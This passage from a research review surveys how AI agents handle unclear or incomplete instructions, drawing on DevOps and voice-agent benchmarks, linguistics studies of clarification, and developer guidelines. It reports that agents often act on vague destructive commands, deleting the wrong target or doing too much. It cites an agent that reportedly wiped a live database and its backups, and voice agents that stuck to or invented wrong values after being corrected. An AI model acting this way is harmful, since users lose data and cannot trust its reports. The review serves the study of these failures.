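*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced UnderspecBench, which comes close to testing whether agents follow such a rule. It uses written commands from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, where a single command can delete a database or shut down a service. The researchers based 69 tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. The tasks include deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

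The researchers wrote 32 versions of each command, 2,208 in all, by varying three features. The action could be clear or vague (four levels). The target could have an exact name or a description, such as "the old one", that fitted several objects (four levels). The system could be a contained development system or a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo (two levels). They call this last feature the blast radius. In the rule, a vaguer target lowers p and a larger blast radius raises L.

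The agents worked in isolated containers with no confirmation step. Afterwards, a program compared the state of the system with what the command should have changed. It marked a run as safe only if the agent took the right action on the right object and did nothing else.

| Agent program and model | Safe | Wrong target or too much | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
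| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The percentages are shares of all runs, and in most of the remaining runs the agent stopped without asking anything. When the agents acted, they chose the wrong target or did too much 56% to 68% of the time.

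The clarity of the target mattered most. Across all agents, the share of safe actions fell from 67.9% when the command named the exact target to 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because an agent that has to pick one of several matching objects will usually pick the wrong one. But the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% when the target was exact. Under the rule, such a large drop in p should have led them to ask far more questions.

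The command's blast radius had almost no effect on how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the command pointed to a contained system and 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or live one. Only the wording differed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same system in both cases. Even so, an engineer would probably be more careful after reading that a command affected live customers.

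Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can see a list of candidates and easily turn it into a question, such as which of three failed servers the user meant. A large blast radius signals danger but doesn't show the agent what information is missing. Vague wording didn't reliably lead to questions either. For example, Claude Code asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness but only 50% at the fourth.

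The models are small or getting old, and newer ones may respond more to the stakes. The numbers also don't predict how often accidents happen at work, where people often review commands before they run. Similar accidents do happen, though. The researchers cite one at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on the company's test system deleted the live database and the backups.

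### AM-Bench and the rules nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, covers a wider range of computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting folder permissions. It tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and run its tools. Each model-harness pair attempted 48 tasks three times in each of seven conditions, for 20,160 runs in total. The researchers scored task completion separately from compliance with constraints, such as not opening a protected file, and they scored compliance even when the instructions omitted the constraints.

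The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered. The researchers instead estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions:

```
estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F
```

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is the actual result, and F is the average result with complete instructions.

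| Instructions | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
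| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions omitted the goal, agents often noticed and asked, so answering their questions would have nearly tripled their success. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes one answer supplies everything the instructions left out.

When a constraint was missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the unstated constraint nearly every time. No one could expect them to obey a rule they hadn't been given, and the benchmark includes tools that encourage them to break it. But the small estimated gain means they hardly ever asked whether they were allowed to do something. For spoken commands, this is probably the most worrying result in the table. If a user leaves out "Don't tell the others until Dina has agreed", an agent that doesn't consider that such a constraint might exist will report high confidence and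 send the emails.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. With incomplete instructions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Similarly, in UnderspecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that models ask more often when they have an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, developers can get agents to ask more often without waiting for a better model.

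Performance on complete instructions also poorly predicted performance on incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna performed best when instructions were complete but ranked fourth and fifth when details were missing.

### Separating a hard task from an unclear request

An agent that reports a single confidence score can't tell its user why the score is low. The agent may be unsure which of 50 similar shirts fits the description, in which case it should look more carefully, or the user may not have given a size, in which case it should ask.

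Matsnev's method prompts the model to give two separate ratings before each action. The model first rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the model must ask for clarification.

To test this, Matsnev removed details from about half the tasks in two existing benchmarks. In the shopping tasks, a request for a black leather item might lose both adjectives. In the household tasks, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the original instruction and carried on. Across five models, the method was better than a single confidence score at asking about the right tasks, but results for individual models varied widely:

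| Model and test | Share of incomplete tasks it asked about | Share of its questions that concerned incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, household | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, household | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, shopping | 70% | 55% |

Shopping may have been harder because a request can seem complete without a colour. Many people who ask for a shirt don't mind which colour they get, whereas moving a mug requires choosing where to put it.

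The extra ratings may have lowered the completion rate. Averaged over all models and tests, agents completed 27.0% of tasks with the new method and 28.6% with the single score, a difference small enough to be chance. Matsnev read some of the failures and found that the agents had spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

The method also does not account for the stakes. The agent must ask the user at 0.5 both when it is about to open a web page and when it is about to delete an account. The rating could help to estimate p in the rule, but a developer would still have to supply L.

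### Choosing questions by how much they reveal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy (H), and the value of a question as the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce it:

```
expected information gain = H(goal | context) − average H(goal | context, question, answer)
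```

With probabilities of 0.857 for Dina and 0.143 for Dana, a question that settles which one the speaker meant provides 0.59 bits of information, the entropy of that choice. If the speaker has three equally likely meetings with Dina, a question that identifies the right one provides 1.58 bits.

Nobody can calculate this for every goal a user might have, so the researchers used a substitute during training, when they knew the user's true goal. After each question and answer, they measured the change in the probability that the model assigned to a written description of that goal. A useful question earned a positive reward, a distracting one could earn a negative reward, and asking nothing earned zero. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards just by asking "Can you tell me more?"

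The trained model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and it asked questions on behalf of a separate agent. The researchers tested it with five agents on 115 shop and 50 airline tasks that began with vague requests:

| Who asked the questions | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| The trained model | 27.3% | 1.2 |

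The trained model asked fewer than half as many questions as a larger untrained one and helped more. The gain was modest, and most of it came from the airline tasks, where a gain of 5.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent. One of the agents completed only 18% of tasks even when it had the full request from the start, so missing information was not its main problem.

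When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions an agent could ask, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21%, then levelled off or fell once the limit reached about 16. A person speaking to a phone would probably give up long before answering that many.

In this design, the model considers whether to ask a question only after the agent has called a tool and seen the result. That works when a search finds nothing, but by then an email has already been sent. Information gain also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. If a calendar offers eight equally likely colours for an entry, asking about the colour gains 3 bits, five times as much as asking whether the speaker meant Dina or Dana, yet the agent should ask about the name.

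### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version warns that an agent might misunderstand a task, for example by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI (2025) advises the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate", which leaves the model to judge when to ask. This advice is close to the rule above, since an action is sensitive in this sense if a wrong assumption would make it harmful.

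On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first and argues that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions as they take more consequential actions. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also revised its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing a task.

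KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The desktop example has the same weakness, because hardly anyone who asks for a tidy desktop wants to lose every file. "Let everyone know" is a harder case, since it could reasonably mean the people invited or the whole team.

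Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that its model Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to unstated standards that a good answer should meet. A very literal agent might move the meeting to a time on Thursday when Dina is away. A very liberal one might decide the speaker is too busy and cancel it. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid waiting for people unnecessarily on long tasks, for example by making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. It should be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

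Both companies therefore want an agent to infer what the speaker probably meant, and to check when a wrong inference would do serious damage. Neither gives a number for how sure the agent should be. Anthropic says it generally prefers principles to strict rules because rules, though they can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Because Claude relies mostly on principles, users can't easily predict whether it will ask before it emails nine people.

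The constitution has no guidance on speech. OpenAI's release note for the new Spec lists changes on memory, personalisation and side effects but none on speech (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2025), written for developers of voice agents, suggests telling the model to respond only to clear audio and to ask for clarification if the speech is unintelligible or noisy. It also suggests labelling each tool as one the agent may use straight away or one that needs the user's confirmation first. The advice on audio helps only when the agent can tell that it heard badly. If the user says "Dina" and the agent clearly hears "Dana", a confirmation label on the email tool might still let the user catch the error.

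### Fewer interruptions or more checking?

One argument for fewer confirmation requests is that users may stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. Anthropic gives fatigue with these requests as a reason for a mode that makes fewer of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people approve without reading. But users who approve nearly every request have little reason to study the next one, and a careless "yes" can give the agent permission for a mistake.

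Spoken questions are more disruptive than typed ones because users can't leave them on a screen for later and may be crossing a road when they hear them. Agents also ask many pointless questions, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in iPrefBench when the researchers told it to look for gaps first.

The case for more checking rests on how agents behave without it. In UnderspecBench, they acted on most commands whose target was unclear, and a reference to a live system barely reduced how often they acted. Ji and colleagues recommend full autonomy only where a mistake would affect only one object, such as a file, and human approval for actions on systems that many people share. On tasks that involved running live services, agents did more than they should have in 60% to 77% of runs.

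To some extent, the two sides are arguing about different kinds of check. One kind is a question the agent asks when it is in doubt. Such questions can be rare and specific, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a well-chosen one is worth more than several routine ones. But the agent has to notice its doubt first, and agents in AM-Bench rarely suspected that a constraint was missing. The other kind depends on the action, so it runs before every email or deletion however confident the agent is. Ji and colleagues would even have the operating system block destructive commands until someone approves them, in case both the model and its harness fail.

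Given this evidence, it makes sense for developers to require confirmation for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, and to let agents use their judgement about everything else. Keeping the list short should help people take each confirmation seriously. For the Dina command, the agent would move the meeting without asking, if this doesn't notify anyone. Before sending the email, it would tell the speaker who will receive it and what it says. Hearing nine names may remind the speaker that Dina hasn't agreed to Thursday yet.

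## Asking for clarification and repairing mistakes aloud

An agent that decides to ask for clarification must also choose which question to ask. After "Move my thing with Dina to Thursday", it could say "Pardon?", "Dina?" or "Which meeting?", and each invites a different answer. Linguists have studied how people choose between such requests, and their findings are a useful guide to what a voice agent should say.

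### Four levels of understanding

The levels of uncertainty in Paek and Horvitz's system resemble four levels that Clark and the linguist Jens Allwood had described independently: attention, hearing, meaning and purpose. Each level depends on the ones before it. For example, a listener can't work out which meeting you mean without hearing what you said.

Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, split the last level in two. A listener may not recognise what the speaker wants, or may recognise it but not yet be ready to go along with it. An agent could have trouble with the Dina command at any of these points:

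| Level | What the listener is unsure of | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether the speaker is addressing them | "Are you talking to me?" |
| Hearing | The words | "Did you say Dina or Dana?" |
| Meaning | What the words refer to | "The budget review or the lunch?" |
| Purpose: recognising it | What the speaker wants to happen | "Shall I move it, or just check whether Thursday works?" |
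| Purpose: accepting it | Whether to go along with it | "Dina is away on Thursday. Do you still want to move it?" |

Schlöder and Fernández looked for questions about purpose in recordings of design meetings. When one person said "I think that's all", another asked "Meeting's over?" to check what the speaker intended. When someone said "I'd say two", the reply was "Why?", which asks for a reason to agree. Of 338 possible clarification requests, 53 were about recognising a purpose and 77 were about accepting it. The search missed roughly half of the clarification requests, so these counts don't show how common each kind is, but they do show that people often question a proposal they have understood. An agent that only checks whether it understood the Dina command would never mention that Dina is away.

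Schlangen (2004), in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, divides the level of meaning more finely. A listener may not know a word, how the sentence fits together, or which person or thing a phrase refers to. The listener may also understand the sentence but not see its relevance. In one of his examples, someone suggests meeting next week and the other person replies that their parents-in-law are visiting on Tuesday. The first person then has to ask whether that makes Tuesday good or bad.

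### One word, several questions

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech for clarification requests. In everyday conversation, these made up just under 4% of sentences. The table shows the forms they found across all the transcripts, with examples for the Dina command:

| Form | Share of requests | Example |
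|---|---|---|
| Conventional phrase | 31% | "Pardon?" |
| Repeated fragment | 29% | "Dina?" |
| Question that spells out the problem | 14% | "What do you mean by 'my thing'?" |
| Short question word | 13% | "Who?" |
| Full repetition | 5% | "Move your thing with Dina to Thursday?" |
| Completing an unfinished sentence | 4% | "...Thursday?" |
| Repetition with a question word | 4% | "Move it to when?" |
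| Repetition that stops before the unclear part | 0.5% | "Move your thing with...?" |

The same form can ask different things. Purver and colleagues identified four readings, and "Dina?" could have any of them:

- "Are you asking me to move a meeting with Dina?"
- "Who is Dina?"
- "Did you say 'Dina'?"
- "Did you mean to say 'Dina'?"

In one recording, a man mentions "spunyarn" and his listener says "Spunyarn?" The man takes this as a check on the word and replies "Spunyarn, yes". The listener then has to ask what spunyarn is (a kind of tarred rope). A voice agent that says only "Dina?" risks the same wasted exchange.

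The first reading accounted for nearly half of all requests, but Schlangen argues that it is too broad. Someone might ask "Are you asking me to move a meeting with Dina?" because they didn't catch the name, or because they know two Dinas. The person answering needs to know which problem the asker has.

The evidence that intonation helps distinguish the two is mixed. Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004), in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, found that 23 of 24 questions about hearing ended on a rising tone, while 88 of 104 questions about what a phrase referred to ended on a falling one. But Rieser and Moore (2005), in *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues*, found no such link in English telephone calls. An agent would therefore do better to put the problem into words, by asking "Did you say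 Dina?" or "Dina from finance?"

People also ask for clarification promptly. In the British transcripts, 96% of clarification requests concerned something said no more than four sentences earlier. An agent that has been working alone for forty minutes can't just ask "Dina?", because the speaker will have moved on. It has to say what it is doing before it asks, and it may still get no answer. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users, who also reply after a delay, often started to repair a misunderstanding but didn't finish.

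### How people ask when they have a job to do

Rodríguez and Schlangen studied 22 German conversations in which one person told another how to build a model plane. Of the 3,962 turns, 230 were clarification requests, or 5.8%. Rieser and Moore studied 31 calls in which a travel agent booked real trips for members of a university research group. They compared both collections with a later version of the British study:

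| | Everyday talk | Model plane | Travel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that asked for clarification | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Requests that offered a guess to confirm | 47% | 62% | 74% |
| Requests that asked for a repetition | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Requests that got no response | 17% | 9% | 6% |

When people had a task to complete, they usually asked for clarification by offering a guess. If a customer gave a day without a month, for example, the travel agent proposed the most likely month ("The fifth of February?") instead of asking for it. A guess lets the other person answer with one word, and it shows how much the listener already understood. Nearly two-thirds of the clarification requests in the travel calls got a yes-or-no answer.

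The causes of trouble depended on the setting. Hearing problems caused 31% of requests on the telephone but only 12% in the model-plane conversations. Words such as "there", which depend on where the speaker is looking or pointing, caused 27% of requests in the model-plane conversations but only one request on the phone. An agent in smart glasses may face both kinds of trouble, because its user can say "move this one" on a noisy street.

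Researchers in these studies had to infer from a transcript why someone asked a question. Schlangen and Fernández, in *Speaking through a noisy channel*, avoided this by causing the hearing problems themselves. One person dictated numbers, sentences and sayings to another over an audio line. In some pairs, a program replaced about 10% of the speaker's signal with noise at random moments. The researchers also changed a word in some sayings, as in "All doors lead to Rome", so that listeners couldn't rely on guessing.

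Listeners asked no question after 71% of the bursts of noise. They asked one after 18% of the bursts that hid part of a word and 55% of those that hid a whole word. They also asked after 30% of the bursts that covered dictated material, but only 1% of those that covered other talk. When more was missing, they were less likely to offer a guess and more likely to repeat the sentence up to the gap, as in "Cris had...?"

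From this, Schlangen and Fernández derive a policy for asking. The listener should first decide whether the missing part matters, then offer a guess if possible and show where the problem is. If they didn't hear something, they should repeat the part they understood, with a rising tone. The people in this experiment could hear the noise, but when a voice agent mishears a word, there is often no gap for it to notice.

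### Repair in twelve languages

These habits are not peculiar to English and German. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes, and in every language they used the same three basic methods:

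| Method | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | The speaker repeats everything |
| Request about one part | "Who?" | The speaker repeats or clarifies that part |
| Offer of a guess | "She had a boy?" | The speaker confirms it |

In all 12 languages, people tended to ask for clarification in the most specific way they could. An open request such as "Huh?" takes the least effort for the listener but makes the speaker do more work, so people mostly used it when they had little information. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when there was noise. If the first request didn't solve the problem, people usually became more specific, and the chance that an open request would follow another was 17%.

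A specific request also keeps the interruption short. On average, the question and its answer together were no longer than the sentence they repaired.

### What a voice agent should say

An agent that followed these habits would usually ask a question like "Move the budget review to Thursday, with Dina or Dana?" instead of saying "Sorry, I didn't get that." The question shows what the agent understood and asks only about the part it is unsure of. The speaker can answer in one word, and will also notice if the agent has the wrong meeting.

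The agent can also confirm one detail while asking for another. Schlangen contrasts "Did you say you want to leave from Potsdam?" with "From Potsdam. To where?" The second, an implicit confirmation, saves a turn. For the Dina command, the agent might say, "The budget review, on Thursday. What time?" A speaker thinking about the time may answer "ten" without noticing that the agent has the wrong meeting, so this method suits details the agent is fairly sure of.

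Schlangen proposed choosing between these methods with a confidence score that covers every stage of understanding, not only speech recognition. Suppose the recogniser scores "Sunday the 13th" at 55 and "Monday the 13th" at 45. The system would have to ask if it relied on the sound alone. But if Monday the 13th is implausible given the conversation, the system can accept Sunday and confirm it in passing. Schlangen built a small prototype, but it used typed input with made-up confidence scores, and he found it hard to set the thresholds by hand.

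*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a more recent system, PARDON, that asks only about the part it misheard. It was trained on conversations recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. By comparing the two transcripts, it learned to find words that the recogniser would probably get right if the audio were clearer. It ignores errors that a repetition wouldn't fix, such as confusing two words that sound the same. It then quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model uses the answer to correct that part and can't change the rest.

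By asking people to repeat words, PARDON reduced the word error rate by up to 24%, under a limit on how often it could interrupt and how many words people had to repeat. On one collection of meetings, with the threshold set so that 70% of the words it flagged were wrong, it found only 39% of the wrong words, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. PARDON also never offers a guess, so its questions are less specific than the ones people prefer. For example, "Dina or Dana?" is easier to answer than "I didn't catch what you said between 'with' and 'to'."

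A spoken question also has to be short, because the listener can't reread it. In an example from *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a system used a single turn to ask a user to repeat part of a sentence, suggest moving closer to the microphone, and ask whether "auto reserves" was the right term and, if not, how to spell the correct one. Someone hearing these requests rather than reading them would probably forget the first by the time the system reached the last. This user did answer, and after several rounds the word error rate fell from 41.0% to 2.4%.

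In another conversation with the same system, the user spelled out a correction, "D-U-N-Z-O", but the system still wrote "Zoe". The agent has to ask the right question and then use the answer.

### Spelling and reading back

When a detail has to be exactly right, people often use a read-back, in which the listener repeats the detail and the speaker confirms or corrects it. Even professionals don't do this consistently. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that hospital trauma teams used closed-loop communication, a procedure of this kind, for 73.5% of spoken medication orders. The study was prompted by an incident in which a spoken order was incomplete and a patient received the wrong type of blood.

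*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests whether voice agents can collect such details. In each of 200 tasks, the agent phones someone to get a missing database entry. The entries are of ten kinds, including names, addresses, dates and medications, and half of each kind are hard, such as a rare surname or a long code. The agent can submit only one answer, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct value.

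A language model with a synthetic voice plays the person on the phone, and it is unusually helpful. It gives the value when asked, spells it accurately on request and corrects any mistake when the agent reads it back. But it never volunteers information, so the agent has to decide when to check.

Each agent attempted every task in normal conditions, with heavy background noise, and with interruptions and restarts in the speech. Ray and Barres counted a task as a robust success only if the agent got it right in all three conditions. They ran the whole test twice with different instructions. The first set suggested letter-by-letter checking if the agent was unsure. The second required the agent to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, correct any errors, get confirmation, and then submit.

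| | Agent chose how to check | Prescribed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Robust success, across four agents | 14% to 41% | 37% to 54% |
| Extra time per call | | 21 to 28 seconds |

A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty was in hearing and correcting the values, not in understanding the job. The protocol helped every agent, slightly more on hard values than on easy ones. Taking 21 to 28 seconds is reasonable for an address that has to be right, but it would be tiresome for every detail of a calendar change. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, makes a similar distinction in its grading rules. Agents are expected to clarify names and codes before an operation they can't undo, but to do so for a simple lookup only if the lookup fails.

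#### Why checking often failed

For three of the agents, Ray and Barres followed what happened after the agent first wrote down a value:

| | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version was wrong | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| Wrong versions the agent checked | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| Correct versions the agent checked | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| Checked errors that ended up correct | 27% | 37% | 24% |

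GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini checked wrong values only somewhat more often than correct ones, so they had a weak ability to detect when they had misheard. Grok checked almost everything. It had the highest success rate of the four agents when they chose how to check, but it was the worst of these three at fixing the errors it checked. It probably succeeded more often because it heard more values correctly initially.

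Most errors survived the check, even though the caller always corrected a wrong read-back. Ray and Barres report that the agents often insisted on the wrong value or replaced it with another invented one. Of the 347 values that were wrong at first, 10% of those with no check ended up correct, compared with 26% of those that were only read back, 24% of those that were only spelled and 35% of those that were both read back and spelled. The agents chose which values to check, so these figures don't prove that combining the methods helped. It would make sense, though, because the two methods catch different errors. Reading back "Sara" can't reveal that the caller spells it "Sarah", but spelling can. A read-back can then catch a letter that the agent misheard during the spelling.

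When agents chose how to check, their robust success depended heavily on the kind of value. It was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 8% for email addresses, and 2% for medications. Dates and phone numbers follow a fixed pattern, which rules out many mishearings. Medications come from a known list, but the agents didn't have it. A personal agent with access to the user's contacts should therefore do better with "Dina" than these agents did with unfamiliar words.

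More reasoning didn't reliably help. With GPT-Realtime-2, a higher reasoning setting raised robust success from 15% to 20% when the agent chose how to check, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% under the protocol. No agent checked more often with the caller voice it handled worst, even though success with that voice was 15 to 28 percentage points lower than with the agent's best voice.

A real caller could make things harder for the agent by mishearing a read-back, which the simulated caller could never do because it received the agent's words without having to recognise them from sound.

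### How errors compound

The chance of an error grows when a call needs several details, as it did in the Dina command. If the errors are independent, an agent that gets 77% of single details right will get two right 59% of the time (0.77²) and all three right 46% of the time (0.77³). Ray and Barres found roughly this decline. In calls that needed three details, the agents got 75% of the individual values right but only 53% of the calls entirely right. Independent errors would have left only 42% of those calls entirely right, so the errors may have been concentrated in certain calls, perhaps those with a voice that was difficult for the agent. The experiment was small, so the difference could also be chance.

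Checking each detail before moving to the next reduced the problem. Under the prescribed protocol, agents completed 64% of calls with several details when they submitted everything at the end. They completed 82% when the system validated each entry and let them try again. Ray and Barres can't separate the effect of validation from that of the second attempt.

This kind of validation works only when the system can detect a wrong value. Checking a name against the calendar won't catch a mix-up between Dana and Dina if the user has meetings with both.

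### Too many questions, too few, or several at once

Most tests of question quality, including the three studies that follow, use written conversations, so they are better evidence about what an agent should ask than about how it should ask aloud.

*LHAW* gave agents long tasks with details removed and let them put questions to a simulated user. A language model then judged the questions. The table covers only the runs in which the agent asked something:

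| Model | Poorly worded question | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 8% | 31% |

The wording problem was mostly compound questions, such as "Which meeting did you mean, what time on Thursday, and who should I tell?" People are less likely to answer every part of a question like this. Newer models may have improved, but compound questions could be a serious problem in speech, even if they are only untidy in writing.

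Asking more questions didn't necessarily help more. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask the user, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. When an agent asked questions and still failed, the judge found it had asked too few 48% of the time, compared with 26% across all runs with questions.

The description of the user also affected how many questions the agent asked. Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user sitting and waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It also recovered less of the lost performance with the executive description. A voice agent could likewise reduce questions by telling its model that the user is walking or driving, but it might then fail to ask one that mattered.

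Vague wording sometimes caused more trouble than a missing detail. When a task said "the file" without naming it, agents often confidently made a wrong assumption, but leaving the detail out entirely could prompt them to ask. "My thing with Dina" carries the same risk, because it sounds as if the speaker has already identified the meeting.

### Training a model when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model with separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking well. Their method is called CIGAsk. The first reward depends on whether the user's question was ambiguous, according to labels in the training data:

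| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The second reward, like Deng and colleagues' information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

```
information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply)
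                 − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)
```

Keeping the copy fixed stops the standard from shifting as the trained model changes. In one test, a user asked for the "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covered 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked "Could you provide more context?", and when the user repeated the request, it answered wrongly. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and got the right figure.

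Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn and tested the models on questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Only the reward for how to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
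| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

Both rewards helped, but the full model would still interrupt people too often. About 16 of every 100 questions in this collection are ambiguous. The model would typically ask for clarification on 14 of those and on 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. The method also needs someone to label which training questions are ambiguous. Because its simulated user always had a fixed goal, it can't teach a model how to respond to a speaker who is still deciding, for example, between Wednesday and Thursday.

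### Asking for what the user can supply

An agent may identify exactly what is missing and still ask a question the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing different kinds of information from 500 software bug reports and having a coding agent try to fix the bugs. Across 700 attempts, its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

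Error information, such as the message the program displayed when it failed, was most strongly associated with success. Details about how to make the fix came next, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. Real reports rarely left out software versions, but omitting them seemed to matter a lot.

The researchers then compared questions that could be answered from the full report with those that couldn't. The answerable ones tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?", while the others often asked about the program's internal workings. For the Dina command, the user could answer "Is it the budget review or the lunch?" but probably not "What is the event's ID?"

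Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that asks questions on behalf of the coding agent. It earned rewards for avoiding questions that the report already answered, for avoiding generic ones, for asking what the user could answer, and for concentrating on the most useful kinds of information. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
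|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers trained it without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions.

The complete reports contained answers to only 37% of even the full version's questions, so it had plenty of room to improve. A real user, though, might know things the report left out or have forgotten things it contained. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions the report couldn't answer, a smaller GPT model asked only questions it had already answered, and CLARITI asked none. Someone walking to a train would also be better off with no question than with one they can't answer.

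## Testing voice agents on whole tasks

An agent can transcribe a command perfectly, ask a sensible question, and still move the wrong meeting. Researchers have to test the whole task, from spoken command to result, to find out how often people get what they wanted.

### From satisfied users to correct databases

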